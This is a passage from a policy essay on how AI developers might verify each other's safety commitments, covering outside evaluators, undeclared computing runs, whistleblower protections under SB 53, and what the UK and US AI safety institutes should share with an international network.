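Outside scrutiny might also discourage a developer from looking for problems it would have to publish. Charnock and colleagues reply in their paper on internal deployments that reviewers can agree to keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality is reasonable for a flaw the developer then fixes, but rivals have to be told when a developer breaks a promise.

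The most serious objection is that a developer could leave projects off the list. If half of all cheating would happen where the evaluator can't see it, the chance of catching a breach falls from 80% to 40%. A clean report then leaves the rival 71% sure that the developer is complying, which is only just enough to keep the rival from racing. Adding the one in five chance of a cover-up lowers that figure to 69%, and the rival races.

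Checking total computing against declared projects should expose a large secret run in the developer's own data centres, but it could miss one on processors rented through another company. Employees may be a better safeguard, because a large run takes many people. SB 53 requires developers to set up internal channels for reporting risks and forbids retaliation against covered employees who disclose them. The evaluator can also publish the share of computing it could account for, so rivals can judge how much might be hidden.

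### Rivals in different countries

Rivals in different countries may not trust an evaluator that answers to the other's government. They could work through AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American institutes should share with an international network of similar bodies.

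Under the proposal, the institutes should by default share any useful information that contains no company secrets and could not advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if leaked. If either condition is not met, they should keep the information from the network for now, although they might share it with a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

Thurnherr puts testing standards and definitions of an AI incident in the open category, "No Brainers". Results of pre-release tests are in the most restricted category, "High Trust", until the model is released, because they could leak to competitors. They then move to a "Gray Area". The institutes would therefore hold back evidence of pacing while a foreign rival could still respond to it.

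A yes-or-no certificate might avoid this problem. The institutes could agree openly on the tests and the threshold, then tell each other only whether their countries' developers are below it. Thurnherr recommends dividing the categories more finely, and a certificate reveals much less than the full results that the "High Trust" category is meant to protect. But each government would still have to trust the other's institute, and a government that suspects a secret national project would have no more reason to believe the institute's certificate than the developer's promise.
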